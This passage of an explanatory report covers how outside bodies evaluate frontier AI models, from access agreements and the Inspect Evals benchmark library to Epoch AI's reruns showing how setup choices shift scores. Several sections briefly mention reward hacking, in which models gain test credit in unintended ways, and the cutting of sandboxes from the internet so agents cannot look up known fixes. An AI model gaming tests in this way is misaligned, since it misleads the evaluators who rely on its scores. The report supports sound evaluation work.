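# Running third-party evaluations of frontier AI models: adopting existing benchmarks and scaling up in-house methods

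## What outside evaluators do and how they get access to models

In third-party evaluation, organisations test AI models that they neither built nor sell. These organisations are government institutes and independent research groups, and they focus on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at the time. They give a model a set of questions or tasks, score its output, and use the scores to judge what a scientist, a programmer or an attacker could do with it. Britain set up the first state-backed institute for such testing in November 2023.

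Developers also test their own models and often know them better than any outsider does, so the case for a second tester rests mainly on independence. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published before it was renamed in February 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute argued that an outsider can check a company's claims without a stake in the answer and can choose which risks to examine. A state body can also use secret knowledge about weapons or hacking to design tests. Another reason is that companies apply different safety thresholds and decide for themselves whether their systems meet them, according to evidence from British parliamentary hearings in 2026 described in the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. An outsider who runs the same test on several companies' models at least gets comparable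 numbers, though the institute considered the science too young for such numbers to certify a system as safe.

The best-funded government tester is the UK AI Security Institute, a directorate of the science ministry. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency. In 2026 it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU's AI Act against the makers of general-purpose models. Singapore's AI Safety Institute is based at Nanyang Technological University and takes part in joint tests run by an international network of such institutes. Japan's institute also belongs to the network and is part of a government agency for information technology. METR, a nonprofit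 in Berkeley, is best known for measuring how long a task an AI agent can complete on its own. Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, runs benchmarks on new models and publishes the results.

### From prompt to score

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called test items, with a fixed way of scoring the answers. For example, an item might be a chemistry question with four options, of which C is correct. An evaluation framework, the software that runs the test, puts the question into a template that tells the model to reason first and finish with a line naming one letter. The framework sends this prompt to the model, stores the reply and passes it to the scorer. For multiple choice, the scorer is a few lines of code that find the final letter and compare it with the answer key, giving 1 for C and 0 for anything else. A model that correctly answers "the third option" instead of "C" gets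 a 0 unless the programmer anticipated that wording.

Open-ended questions have no answer letter to match, so a second language model, called an LLM judge, usually scores the responses using a marking guide. The UK institute had subject experts write its guides and calibrated the judges against marks from human experts.

The score is the share *p* of items that the model got right, and with *n* items its standard error is

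√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

The formula treats the questions as a random draw from a larger pool of similar ones. It gives the typical distance between the model's score on this draw and the score it would get on the whole pool. A single question, scored 0 or 1, has variance *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging *n* independent questions divides the variance by *n*, and taking the square root gives the standard error in the same units as the score. Halving the standard error therefore takes four times as many questions. A model that gets 70% of 200 questions right has a standard error of about 3.2 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 64% to 76%.

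Agent tasks are more complex to run. The UK institute has made heavy use of "capture the flag" challenges, a format from hacking competitions in which the agent must find a secret string, the flag, on a target computer. The evaluator starts a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that contains the target and a machine for the agent to work from. A language model only produces text, so it also needs a scaffold, software that gives it tools and lets it act in a loop. The scaffold describes the task and lists the tools. The model writes a command, and the scaffold runs it in the sandbox, adds the output to the conversation and calls the model again. After dozens of rounds, the agent may have found an outdated web server, failed with two attacks on it, succeeded with a third and read the file containing the flag. It then submits the flag, and the scorer checks it against the correct string.

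The loop also stops when the agent uses up its token budget, the limit on how much text it may read and write in one attempt (a token is a word or part of a word). The conversation grows with every round and the model rereads all of it each time, so long attempts use up the budget quickly. An agent may therefore fail only because its budget was too small.

The framework keeps a transcript, which records every message, tool call and result in the attempt. The transcript matters because an agent can reach the correct end state and still have done something wrong on the way. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, gave the example of a test that checks only whether an agent booked the right flight. Such a test will miss a serious mistake the agent made while booking it.

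How capable a model looks also depends on how much effort the evaluator puts into elicitation, which means adjusting prompts, tools and settings so that a test shows what the model can do. The UK institute's methods ranged from rewording prompts to extra training and breaking the model's safeguards, yet the institute did not claim to come near what a determined attacker could get out of a system. But an evaluator who tunes the scaffold on the same tasks that later count towards the score will overestimate the model, so the institute keeps separate tasks for tuning and testing.

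### Adopting a benchmark and enlarging a method

An evaluator can adopt benchmarks that others have published, or invent a test and develop it until it runs routinely on many models. These two kinds of work require different people and go wrong in different ways.

A published benchmark already has questions and an answer key, but the evaluator needs to re-implement it in its own software, which is called porting. Many ports use Inspect, the open-source framework that the UK institute released in May 2024, and the Inspect Evals library collects them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that several other national institutes and independent evaluators already work with Inspect, including some in the US. Porting requires software engineers more than chemists or hackers, and the computing bill for question-and-answer benchmarks is mostly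 the price of the model's replies. However, public questions may end up in a model's training data (contamination), and the best models may score so high on a popular benchmark that it no longer separates them (saturation).

An evaluator that develops its own test needs experts to write the tasks and marking guides, people to attempt the tasks so that the scores have a human baseline, and engineers to build and secure the environments. In return, it can keep the items from the public and from developers. Holding the test out in this way protects it against contamination but does not slow saturation. In December 2026, for example, the UK institute published results from "Zero Energy", a simulated company network that it called its hardest cyberattack test. The test had taken five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity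 test* (2026), and OpenAI's models solved it the first time the institute used it. GPT-6.2 Astra needed 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 worth of tokens, TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli* reported. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, said his staff had expected this series of tests to last much longer.

Evaluators can buy in some of the expertise they lack. The British procurement notice on Contracts Finder (2025) records a £2.3 million contract, running from October 2024 to March 2025, to administer a fund for outside evaluations. The stated aim was to "massively increase" the number of tests in the institute's suite.

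Time is scarcer, especially when a company is about to release a model. The UK institute's early plan therefore started with automated tests, which take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. If they turn up something worrying, staff spend another week or two on manual elicitation and some red teaming, in which specialists probe the model themselves. Only a large jump in capability justifies several weeks of full expert red teaming, perhaps with a study of whether people perform a task better with the model than without it. The plan depends on the automated tests, because if they missed something worrying, nobody would look further. The institute listed this problem as an open scientific question.

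### Kinds of access

The easiest way to access a model is through its public interface. The evaluator opens an account, pays by the token and sends prompts as any customer would, without asking permission. This kind of access comes only after the model is released, and the safeguards are on. If the model refuses to help with a hacking task, the evaluator learns something about its safeguards but little about how well it can hack. The test items also pass through the developer's servers, so the developer could see items that were meant to be held out.

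Evaluators need the developer's consent to test a model before release, and they normally get it under a standing agreement. The version they test is not always identical to the one later released. After the Zero Energy results, OpenAI pointed out that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber requests.

Some agreements also include a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. This version is suited to testing what a model could do if an attacker got past its protections, but not to predicting what an ordinary user will get. Zero Energy was a test of this kind. Its simulated network also had no human defenders, so it measured attacking skill under favourable conditions, though the institute regarded the result as a lower bound on what the models can do.

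Evaluators need no agreement to test open-weight models, because anyone with the hardware can download the parameters and run the model. The developer cannot watch the test or withdraw the model halfway through, and the evaluator is free to retrain it. However, the evaluator has to supply the computing hardware, which for the largest models means a server full of expensive chips. An evaluator without agreements also can't test the newest capabilities. The AI Security Institute found that on cyber tasks two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the leading closed models from four to seven months earlier.

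### Agreements in the US and the dispute over British access

CAISI's agreements are the fullest public example of how a government obtains the kinds of access that are harder to get. It signed the first, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. On 5 May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the new agreements cover evaluation before release, assessment afterwards, joint research, and testing in classified environments. Developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

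The Associated Press reported in November that the centre had no permanent director, had stopped publishing its research, and had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said the administration had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. The White House finalised the voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. American government evaluators may well have better access than any other government's, but the public can currently see very little of what they find.

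Auditors hired by AI companies may soon join these outside evaluators. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have each agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for completing the audits. An auditor that the company picks and pays is also less independent than a public institute.

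The UK institute also depends on voluntary agreements. Kanishka Narayan, now the AI minister, stated in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that it had tested over 30 models since 2023, all in voluntary collaboration with developers. Companies can therefore release models without giving the institute early access, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had done so. De Zoete told a parliamentary committee chair that no organisation outside the US had received access, and that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release as usual.

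On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico, citing unnamed sources, reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the British testers until US agencies had examined them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed this to Bloomberg. Ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely.

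On 12 October Narayan announced that the institute was evaluating "the latest generation of models", including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan told reporters that "you have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", The Indian Express reported. Access to OpenAI's models, at least, was working again by the time of GPT-6.2 Astra. The legal position has not changed. The Commons committee wants a separate regulator that could require independent verification of safety claims and delay or prohibit deployment. The prime minister, in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, instead offered companies and other countries the institute's help with evaluations, which developers can decline.

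### The EU's legal powers and its contractors

In the EU, developers have no such choice. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to request technical documentation from makers of general-purpose models, run evaluations, demand corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The power to evaluate comes from Article 92 of the AI Act. The summary on the European Commission's *Article 92* page says the Commission may appoint independent experts and request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* lists model weights, internal access and the infrastructure that hosts the model among the things the Commission could request under draft rules for these proceedings.

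The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, some of them about independent external evaluations, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers are insufficient, it can conduct its own evaluation.

The Office probably doesn't have enough staff for many of those. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the evaluation unit. The Office therefore relies on contractors, whom it sought through a €9 million tender reported in MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (May 2025). In the tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the European Commission asks bidders both to develop new evaluation tools that stay private to the Commission and to bring existing ones into use, so the Office is paying for both jobs, which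 other evaluators do largely in-house.

FAR.AI, a Californian research nonprofit, leads the group that won the part on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It promises the Office threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models (*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*). The biological tests will come from SecureBio (2026), which had earlier won a contract from CAISI for similar work. Because the US and the EU have bought biological tests from the same specialists, any agreement between their results will be weaker evidence than agreement between independently developed tests.

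## Porting published benchmarks: the Inspect Evals library

An evaluator can run a published benchmark from the code its creators released, but researchers seldom maintain such code, and every organisation that repairs it for its own use repeats the others' work. Inspect Evals, a library of ported benchmarks, is an attempt to do the repairs once and share them. The UK institute built it with the Vector Institute, a Canadian research centre, and Arcadia Impact, a London organisation that ran the project under contract from January 2025. Allaire presented the library in November 2024, in *Announcing Inspect Evals*, with "dozens" of benchmarks, and complained that organisations had until then kept their ports private, so outsiders could not review them. Several of the first ports were agent benchmarks that used to take a long time to set up and now needed a single command.

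The library had more than 70 benchmarks by mid-2025 (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025, *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*) and more than 90 that September. The latest count, from May 2026, is over 120 benchmarks and over 200 tasks, according to Inspect Evals' *About the Register*. A task is one runnable version of a benchmark, and a benchmark can have several. For example, CyberMetric, a set of cybersecurity questions, comes in four sizes from 80 to 10,000 questions. UK AISI's "over 200 pre-built evaluations" for its Inspect framework is a different count, because the list in its *Evals* also includes benchmarks from another package, Inspect Harbor, and lists a few benchmarks twice.

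In a funding appeal from autumn 2025, Arcadia Impact named the UK institute, CAISI, METR and the research organisation RAND among the library's users. Some of them run a public benchmark before a testing exercise to make sure they have connected a new model correctly, or afterwards to check a surprising result from their own tests.

### Choosing and planning a port

The maintainers find candidate benchmarks in technical reports, a newsletter on evaluations and suggestions from users. They estimate how hard each would be to implement and give some preference to subjects the library has few benchmarks on.

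Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* favours benchmarks that researchers already use or cite, and that come from a major AI company, a credible academic group or a well-known evaluation organisation. Frontier models should still struggle with the benchmark, or at least get clearly different scores on it. Agent tasks take priority over simple question-and-answer tasks. The dataset, tasks and scoring need to be clearly defined, and other people should be able to replicate the results. Someone must also have published a score for at least one frontier model, so that the maintainers can check the port against it. They may turn down a benchmark without such a score unless there is a strong strategic need for it. These rules are sensible for quality control, but they probably exclude some good new benchmarks from small groups.

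scBench, which the biology software company LatchBio published in 2026, meets most of the criteria. It tests whether an agent can analyse data from single-cell RNA sequencing, a laboratory method that measures which genes are active in individual cells. The agent gets a data file and an instruction in ordinary language, such as to filter out low-quality cells. It then has to write its answer to a file, which a program checks. LatchBio has released only 30 of the 394 tasks, so the port described in Inspect Evals' *scBench* covers just those.

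Contributors in the library's volunteer programme had to write a Benchmark Development Plan before writing any code. The plan covered the scope, method, scoring and how they intended to verify the port. A project manager and another volunteer reviewed it. Inspect Evals' *Benchmark Implementation Methodology* lists questions to settle at this stage, such as the dataset's licence, which part of the dataset to use, whether models may have seen it in training, and what score a trivial agent would get by guessing or returning blank answers. That score is useful early because a high score for blank answers would point to a broken scorer. The guide also calls for a log of design decisions and the reason for each, which helps anyone who later gets a different score find out why.

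### Writing the code

The contributor first writes the code that loads the dataset. Under the library's standards, this code should pin the dataset to one exact version, so that its owner can't change the test without anyone noticing. The contributor then checks the number of items against the paper and reads a few items at random. The scBench port downloads each data file, some as large as 1.5 GB, from Hugging Face into the sandbox before the agent starts, and the download counts towards the ten-minute time limit. On a first run, the download takes about four minutes on average and up to ten for the larger files, so an agent can run out of time before it has done anything. The documentation suggests doubling the limit.

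Contributors next try the prompt on five to ten items with a cheap model and check that the prompt and the replies match the paper's description. scBench's original prompt described the model only as a helpful assistant that could do anything. The first version of the port mentioned bioinformatics and listed useful software libraries, a hint that models in the original test didn't get. The engineer who made the port later removed the difference.

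The tools were harder to get right. In the original test, the agent writes blocks of shell commands, often a whole analysis in one block. The first version of the port offered a separate Python tool that started afresh at every call, so data loaded in one step was gone in the next, and the model got errors that had nothing to do with biology. The port also misapplied the original limit of 100 steps. It counted every message as a step, but a step in the original was a message from the model plus the output that came back, so the port allowed only about half as many turns. The port now runs the original agent software inside the sandbox by default if the user has installed an extra package. Some differences remain even then, such as Inspect cutting off a tool's output after 16 kilobytes when the original allowed a megabyte.

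The engineer also rewrote scBench's five scorers. One accepts a number within a set tolerance, and another compares lists of genes. Small conventions can change the result, such as whether the text "6420" counts as the number 6420 or whether capitalization matters in gene names. The original benchmark gives zero to an agent that never writes its answer file. In an experiment, the engineer accepted answers from the chat text instead, and pass rates rose by about ten percent. The final port keeps the stricter rule because its scores would otherwise not be comparable with the original's.

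In *ReconBench*, Amanfu (2026) found a similar problem when he used Inspect to replicate a study of how well language models reconstruct signalling networks in heart cells. He traced the main failure to mismatched answer formats rather than poor reasoning. For evaluations that compare systems using an LLM judge, Inspect Evals' *Best Practices for Evaluations* recommends calibrating the judge on 50 to 100 answers marked by people or a stronger model.

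Contributors then write unit tests, which check single components such as a scorer or a tool. A scripted stand-in replaces the model, so these tests incur no model fees and give the same result every time. An end-to-end test runs a few items through the whole port with a real model. Contributors can also include a "gold" solver, a program that submits the right answer. If it doesn't get full marks, something is wrong with the scorer or the sandbox.

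Volunteers worked in pairs and ran each other's ports on part of the data. By 2026 the maintainers also had a language model do a first review of proposed changes, but a human maintainer still reviewed the code before accepting a new benchmark.

### What the logs revealed

An agent that fails because a tool crashed gets the same zero as one that lacks the biology knowledge. The maintainers therefore read the run transcripts in the logs to confirm that a frontier model or a person could complete the items. Before the rules changed in May 2026, Inspect Evals' *Evaluation Checklist* required contributors to analyze the transcripts for each model, though they could limit the analysis to a random 100.

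Automated scanners do part of this reading. They look for failures with outside causes such as network trouble or missing software, correct answers in the wrong format, refusals on ethical grounds, and reward hacking, where a model gets credit in an unintended way. Contributors can add their own scanners and choose whether a finding cancels a success, a failure or both. Scanning is faster than reading by hand but can miss subtler problems.

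The engineer who ported scBench read 60 logs by hand, 30 each from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from the original set-up. The models passed 26 of the 60 attempts. They had trouble loading the data in 20 logs and gave a wrong answer in only eight, so they often failed before starting the analysis.

Some of the hardest tasks used files from a sequencing platform called MissionBio. These files have the usual extension for single-cell data but a different internal layout, so the standard loading command fails, with an error message that doesn't mention the file type. Agents that passed responded to the error by opening the file with a more basic tool. Many of the others repeated the standard command with small variations until they ran out of attempts. Because this looked like another fault in the port, the engineer checked the files and found that they were the intended ones. These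 were therefore real failures by the models, whereas the vanishing data had been the port's fault, and the engineer could not have distinguished the two from the scores alone.

### The 5% rule

The last step is to compare the port's score with a published one. Under the rule that Abbas and colleagues describe, contributors ran frontier models on the port, and the result had to be within 5% of the reference. Somebody had to investigate any larger gap, but it didn't lead to automatic rejection. Such gaps were fairly common because papers often leave out settings like the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are.

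Contributors ran the whole dataset when they could. To limit costs, they often ran a random 10 to 20% of the items instead, or as many as $100 would pay for. The maintainers acknowledged that small samples add noise and can miss rare but important cases, and they called their cost caps arbitrary.

The noise is large compared with the 5% margin. GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, is a typical benchmark of the question-and-answer kind. Suppose that a model's published score is 80%, that the port is flawless, and that the contributor tests it on 40 questions, about a fifth of the set. The standard error is

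√(0.8 × 0.2 / 40) ≈ 0.063,

or about 6 percentage points. (It is a little smaller, 5.6 points, if one allows for the fact that the 40 questions come from a fixed set of 198.) One standard error is therefore already wider than the margin. To land within 5 points of the published score, the model has to get between 30 and 34 of the 40 questions right. The binomial distribution gives that a probability of about 68%, so a flawless port would miss the margin roughly one time in three.

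Now suppose the scorer wrongly rejects one correct answer in ten. The model's expected score drops from 80% to 72%, a serious error in a benchmark for comparing models. Yet the port's score would still be within the margin about 40% of the time.

The test does catch large faults. A scorer that discarded half of the correct answers would almost never pass, even on 40 questions, so the rule was a reasonable quick check for broken code. But a pass on 40 questions is weak evidence that a port reproduces the original to within 5 points.

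When a correct port misses the margin, an engineer spends time looking for a fault that doesn't exist, and may adjust settings until the number matches. Nobody has a reason to look for faults in a port that passes, even if it has them. Running all 198 questions would remove the noise from the choice of questions, leaving only the variation between runs caused by the model's randomness.

By early 2026 the maintainers had changed the procedure. The instructions for coding agents in Inspect Evals' *AGENTS.md* call for testing with three models from at least two companies. Each model should run on the full dataset or on as much of it as $5 of computing covers, whichever is cheaper. If $5 covers fewer than 20 items, the agent should tell the contributor that the budget is too small for a meaningful test.

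Using several models helps, since a scorer that misses correct answers will probably lower all their scores. But the samples can still be small. Every model gets the same number of questions, so the most expensive one limits the sample size. The instructions assume that Google's Gemini reasoning models use about ten times as many tokens as the others. If the others need 1,000 tokens per answer, Gemini needs 10,000, which costs 12 cents at the listed price of $12 per million output tokens. If we ignore the cost of the prompts, $5 buys about 41 answers, almost exactly the sample size in the GPQA example.

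Reporting has improved more than sampling. The spring 2026 format in Inspect Evals' *Make an Evaluation Report* lists the port's score beside the published score, with the difference, the number of items and the standard error. It has no 5% threshold, and readers can use these figures to judge whether the difference is larger than the noise. The library's guidance also recommends repeated runs or paired comparisons when contributors have the resources.

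scBench is a case where the gap was too large to ignore. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 15 of the 30 public tasks in the original set-up but only nine in the port, a drop from 50% to 30%. The engineer put this down mainly to the replacement tools, and the scores moved closer together once the port ran the original agent software. The library's documentation lists the 30% result, with a standard error of 8.5 points. It also says that scores on the 30 public tasks will differ from the paper's, which cover all 394.

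### How one faulty port spreads

Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that an error in a port can spread to everyone who uses a popular library. They add that a central library could become a single point of failure, and that evaluators who all run the same benchmarks may overlook the same capabilities.

A member of the UK institute's technical staff said in support of the 2025 funding appeal that CAISI had based its version of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, on the library's port. A fault in that port could therefore affect both British and American scores, although none has come to light.

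In principle, sharing also lets a user who finds a fault get it fixed for everyone, but somebody has to notice the fault first. Users notice when a port crashes, but other failures are silent. In September 2025, six staff of the UK institute and two of CAISI sent Arcadia Impact detailed feedback, which also described silent failures such as badly configured tools and undetected reward hacking. Users who didn't trust the ports ran their own quality checks, so some of the duplicated work that the library should have ended continued.

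One safeguard is a version number for each task. Contributors should raise it whenever a change could affect results, so that nobody unknowingly compares scores from before and after the change.

### Volunteers, money and upkeep

Volunteers did much of the work. Arcadia Impact organised them into five-week cohorts, each with one technical project manager and five to ten engineers. They spent the first week on introductions and training, then wrote their plans, built the ports, and submitted the code with a report on the results. The work gave them practice in a field where training is scarce and added ports to the library at low cost. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, paid for the coordination, and the UK institute paid for development and maintenance.

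A port needs maintenance long after it is built because it relies on outside datasets, software packages and container images (the files from which a sandbox starts), any of which can change. When Hugging Face released version 4.0.0 of its software, some ports stopped working. Other changes make a port behave differently without any error message. The maintainers also had to repeat their manual tests whenever somebody updated a port. Each new port added to this upkeep and could also break older ones, because all the ports belonged to one package and the new port might require a different version of shared software. As the number of users grew, the maintainers also received more bug reports and proposed changes.

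The budget did not grow with the work. Arcadia Impact valued everything it had delivered by September 2025 at about £110,000, and it expected £53,000 from the UK institute for September to November. It had asked to double its capacity from the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff to 3, but got 1.2 because of the institute's budget limits and a new requirement to include value-added tax in the price.

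The library's maintainers aimed to respond to bug reports and proposed changes within three days. They estimated that meeting this target more than 80% of the time took at least 68 hours of engineering work, and they were on course to have fewer than 45. They therefore asked for $50,000 in bridge funding to pay for the equivalent of three full-time staff until the end of November. Regrantors, people who hand out money on behalf of larger donors, provided the full sum. One of them, Marius Hobbhahn, argued that a large funder should be supporting the project with hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars.

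### From library to register

On 8 May 2026 the Inspect Evals maintainers stopped accepting code for new benchmarks, explaining that they could no longer maintain quality and compatibility in a single package. Full quality checks for every submission took too much effort and put contributors off, but without the checks users couldn't tell which ports to rely on. Existing ports stay in the library. New ones are listed in a register, which holds a short file pointing to the code in its creator's own repository.

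That file specifies one exact version of the code, which users download and install separately from the library. A new port can therefore no longer break an old one, and the creator's later edits don't reach users until somebody updates the entry.

The entry requirements in Inspect Evals' register guide are light. The code must be installable, use Inspect and mark its tasks in the standard way. Automated checks confirm that the repository is public, that the named version exists and that the benchmark isn't already in the register under the same name. Anthropic's Claude then reviews the code to check that the tasks look runnable, that the description matches the code, and that there are no security problems, such as password theft or running a tested model's code outside a sandbox. Maintainers can overrule Claude's objections.

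The library's earlier quality standards are now only recommendations, and comparing a port's scores with published ones is optional. This solves much of the maintenance problem by shifting the work to the ports' creators, but it leaves some of the checking to users. Evaluators who take a benchmark from the register for a serious test should probably run their own comparison, on more than 40 questions.

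Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, now maintains the project, according to UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), the description of the version released on 23 November. Only pre-approved contributors may still propose code changes. Other users can report faults and upload logs that show the problem, which the maintainers read to find the cause.

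## Why one benchmark gives different scores: Epoch AI's reruns

Two evaluators can run the same questions through correct code and still publish different scores. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on GPQA Diamond, the 198 science questions from the example above. Epoch AI ran that model 16 times with a lightly modified copy of the Inspect Evals port, and it averaged 55%, plus or minus 3 points. Epoch attributed the gap to different settings but could not identify which ones, because evaluators often don't publish their prompt or temperature.

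Epoch's staff later examined the whole evaluation process, from the wording of the prompt to the company that hosts the model, to find what changes scores. They used GPQA Diamond as the simple case and SWE-bench Verified for agents. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 issues that users reported in 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets a project's code and the description of one issue, and has to fix it. The fix must then pass tests that the agent never sees.

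### Prompt and sampling settings

An evaluator running GPQA has little to decide beyond the prompt and the sampling settings, mainly the temperature. Epoch AI compared four public implementations and found that no two were identical. The research group EleutherAI sets the temperature to 0 for models it accesses over the internet, while two OpenAI libraries default to 0.5 and 1. Some prompts tell the model to think step by step, and others only explain how to format the answer.

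Epoch then ran gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with different prompts and temperatures. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, which was not a statistically significant difference with so few questions. Epoch saw about as much variation when it repeated runs without changing anything. The prompt therefore seems to matter little for current reasoning models on multiple-choice questions.

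If so, developers' own scores should agree with Epoch's. To check, Epoch AI took the best model it had tested from each of eight developers:

| Model | Developer's score (%) | Epoch's score (%) | Epoch's standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 |
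| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 |

(Mistral had published no score, so Epoch used another evaluator's figure that the company endorsed.)

None of the differences was significant. The developers' figures were higher for six of the eight models, but on average by only 0.7 points. This is good evidence against gross inflation, but it can't rule out a small bias in the developers' favor. With standard errors this large, a single model's score would have to be off by four to six points for the difference to be significant. The check also covers only one model per developer and one easy-to-run benchmark.

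### Scaffold

Agent benchmarks leave many more choices to the evaluator, including the scaffold. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch found that switching the scaffold changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, by up to 15%. The scaffold affected scores more than any other setup choice, and weaker models were more sensitive to it.

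On 12 February 2026, Epoch replaced its scaffold, sandboxes and token limits and reran key models. Their scores improved "significantly", according to the change log in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. Because Epoch changed all three at once, the new scores don't show how much each change contributed. Epoch removed the older results from its default graph so that readers would not mistake the effect of the better set-up for progress in the models.

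The new scaffold is still a simple loop, with a reminder after each turn of how many tokens the model has left. The model can run shell commands and has two tools for editing files, one in the style of Anthropic's interface and one in the style of OpenAI's. Epoch chose these because other developers often adopt them and they have hardly changed over several generations of coding models. The token limits are now high enough (2 million, plus 20 million that the model rereads from a cache) that the only agents Epoch has seen reach them were stuck in a loop or had similar trouble.

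### Execution environment

Some test items don't run reliably on an evaluator's computers. Epoch leaves out 16 of the 500 SWE-bench issues for reasons such as tests that need internet access or software versions that conflict. OpenAI ran only 477 for several of its models. Epoch used published results for GPT-5 Mini to estimate the effect of leaving out the 16 issues, and found that the model's score would have changed from 59.9% to 59.8%. The difference could be at most 3.2 points, for a model that solved every other issue and none of these. Epoch also cuts the sandbox off from the internet and deletes the project's later history, because an agent could otherwise look up the human fix.

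The hardware a benchmark runs on also affects scores. Anthropic noticed this when its results on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents, didn't match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of its tasks were failing because of faults in the sandbox, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system guaranteed each sandbox that amount but shut it down the moment it used more, so a brief spike in memory could end a good attempt. The company that hosts the leaderboard's sandboxes allows such spikes.

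Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes running the benchmark with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks under six hardware allocations, from strict enforcement of the recommended limits to no limits. Sandbox faults fell from 5.8% under strict limits to 2.1% with three times the recommended resources and 0.5% without limits. The success rate rose by 6 percentage points between strict limits and no limits. Only about 2 of those points came from tripling the resources, a change small enough to be noise. Most agents whose sandboxes had crashed under the strict limits were not on the way to a correct solution anyway.

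Above three times the recommended resources, success rose by almost 4 points while faults fell by only 1.6. The rest of the gain came from agents using methods that the tighter limits had prevented. In one task, which involves fitting a statistical model, some models began by installing several large data-science packages and ran out of memory before writing any code of their own. Others wrote the mathematics from scratch and needed very little memory. Tight limits therefore favour agents that use few resources, and raising the limits shifts the advantage to agents that use whatever is available.

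Anthropic repeated the test on 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten attempts at each. Five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points, as expected for less demanding tasks. The engineers advise readers to be sceptical of any leaderboard lead under 3 points unless the set-ups match. They found that the effect went in the same direction for several Anthropic models, but they did not test other companies' models rigorously. They also noticed that success rates varied with the time of day, probably because models respond more slowly when traffic is heavy, though they did not measure this. A developer can avoid the problem by reserving hardware for its tests, but an outside evaluator can't easily do so.

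### Scorer

A strict scorer can push a model's GPQA score below the 25% expected from guessing. Yi-34B-Chat, an older model, averaged 15% over Epoch's 16 runs because it often didn't put its answer in the required form. In benchmarks where a second model grades the answers or plays a customer, the choice of that model can also change the score considerably.

Scorers can also be too lenient. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR asked software maintainers to review agents' solutions that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. METR does not treat this as a fundamental limit on the agents' ability, because they had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human programmer would. But a score of 60% on this benchmark doesn't mean that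 an agent can finish 60% of real issues unaided.

If an evaluator stores models' answers, it can fix some scoring faults later. In January 2026, Epoch AI found faults in two problems from its own mathematics benchmark, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. One fault was in the scorer, so Epoch could regrade the stored answers without rerunning the models.

### Programming interface

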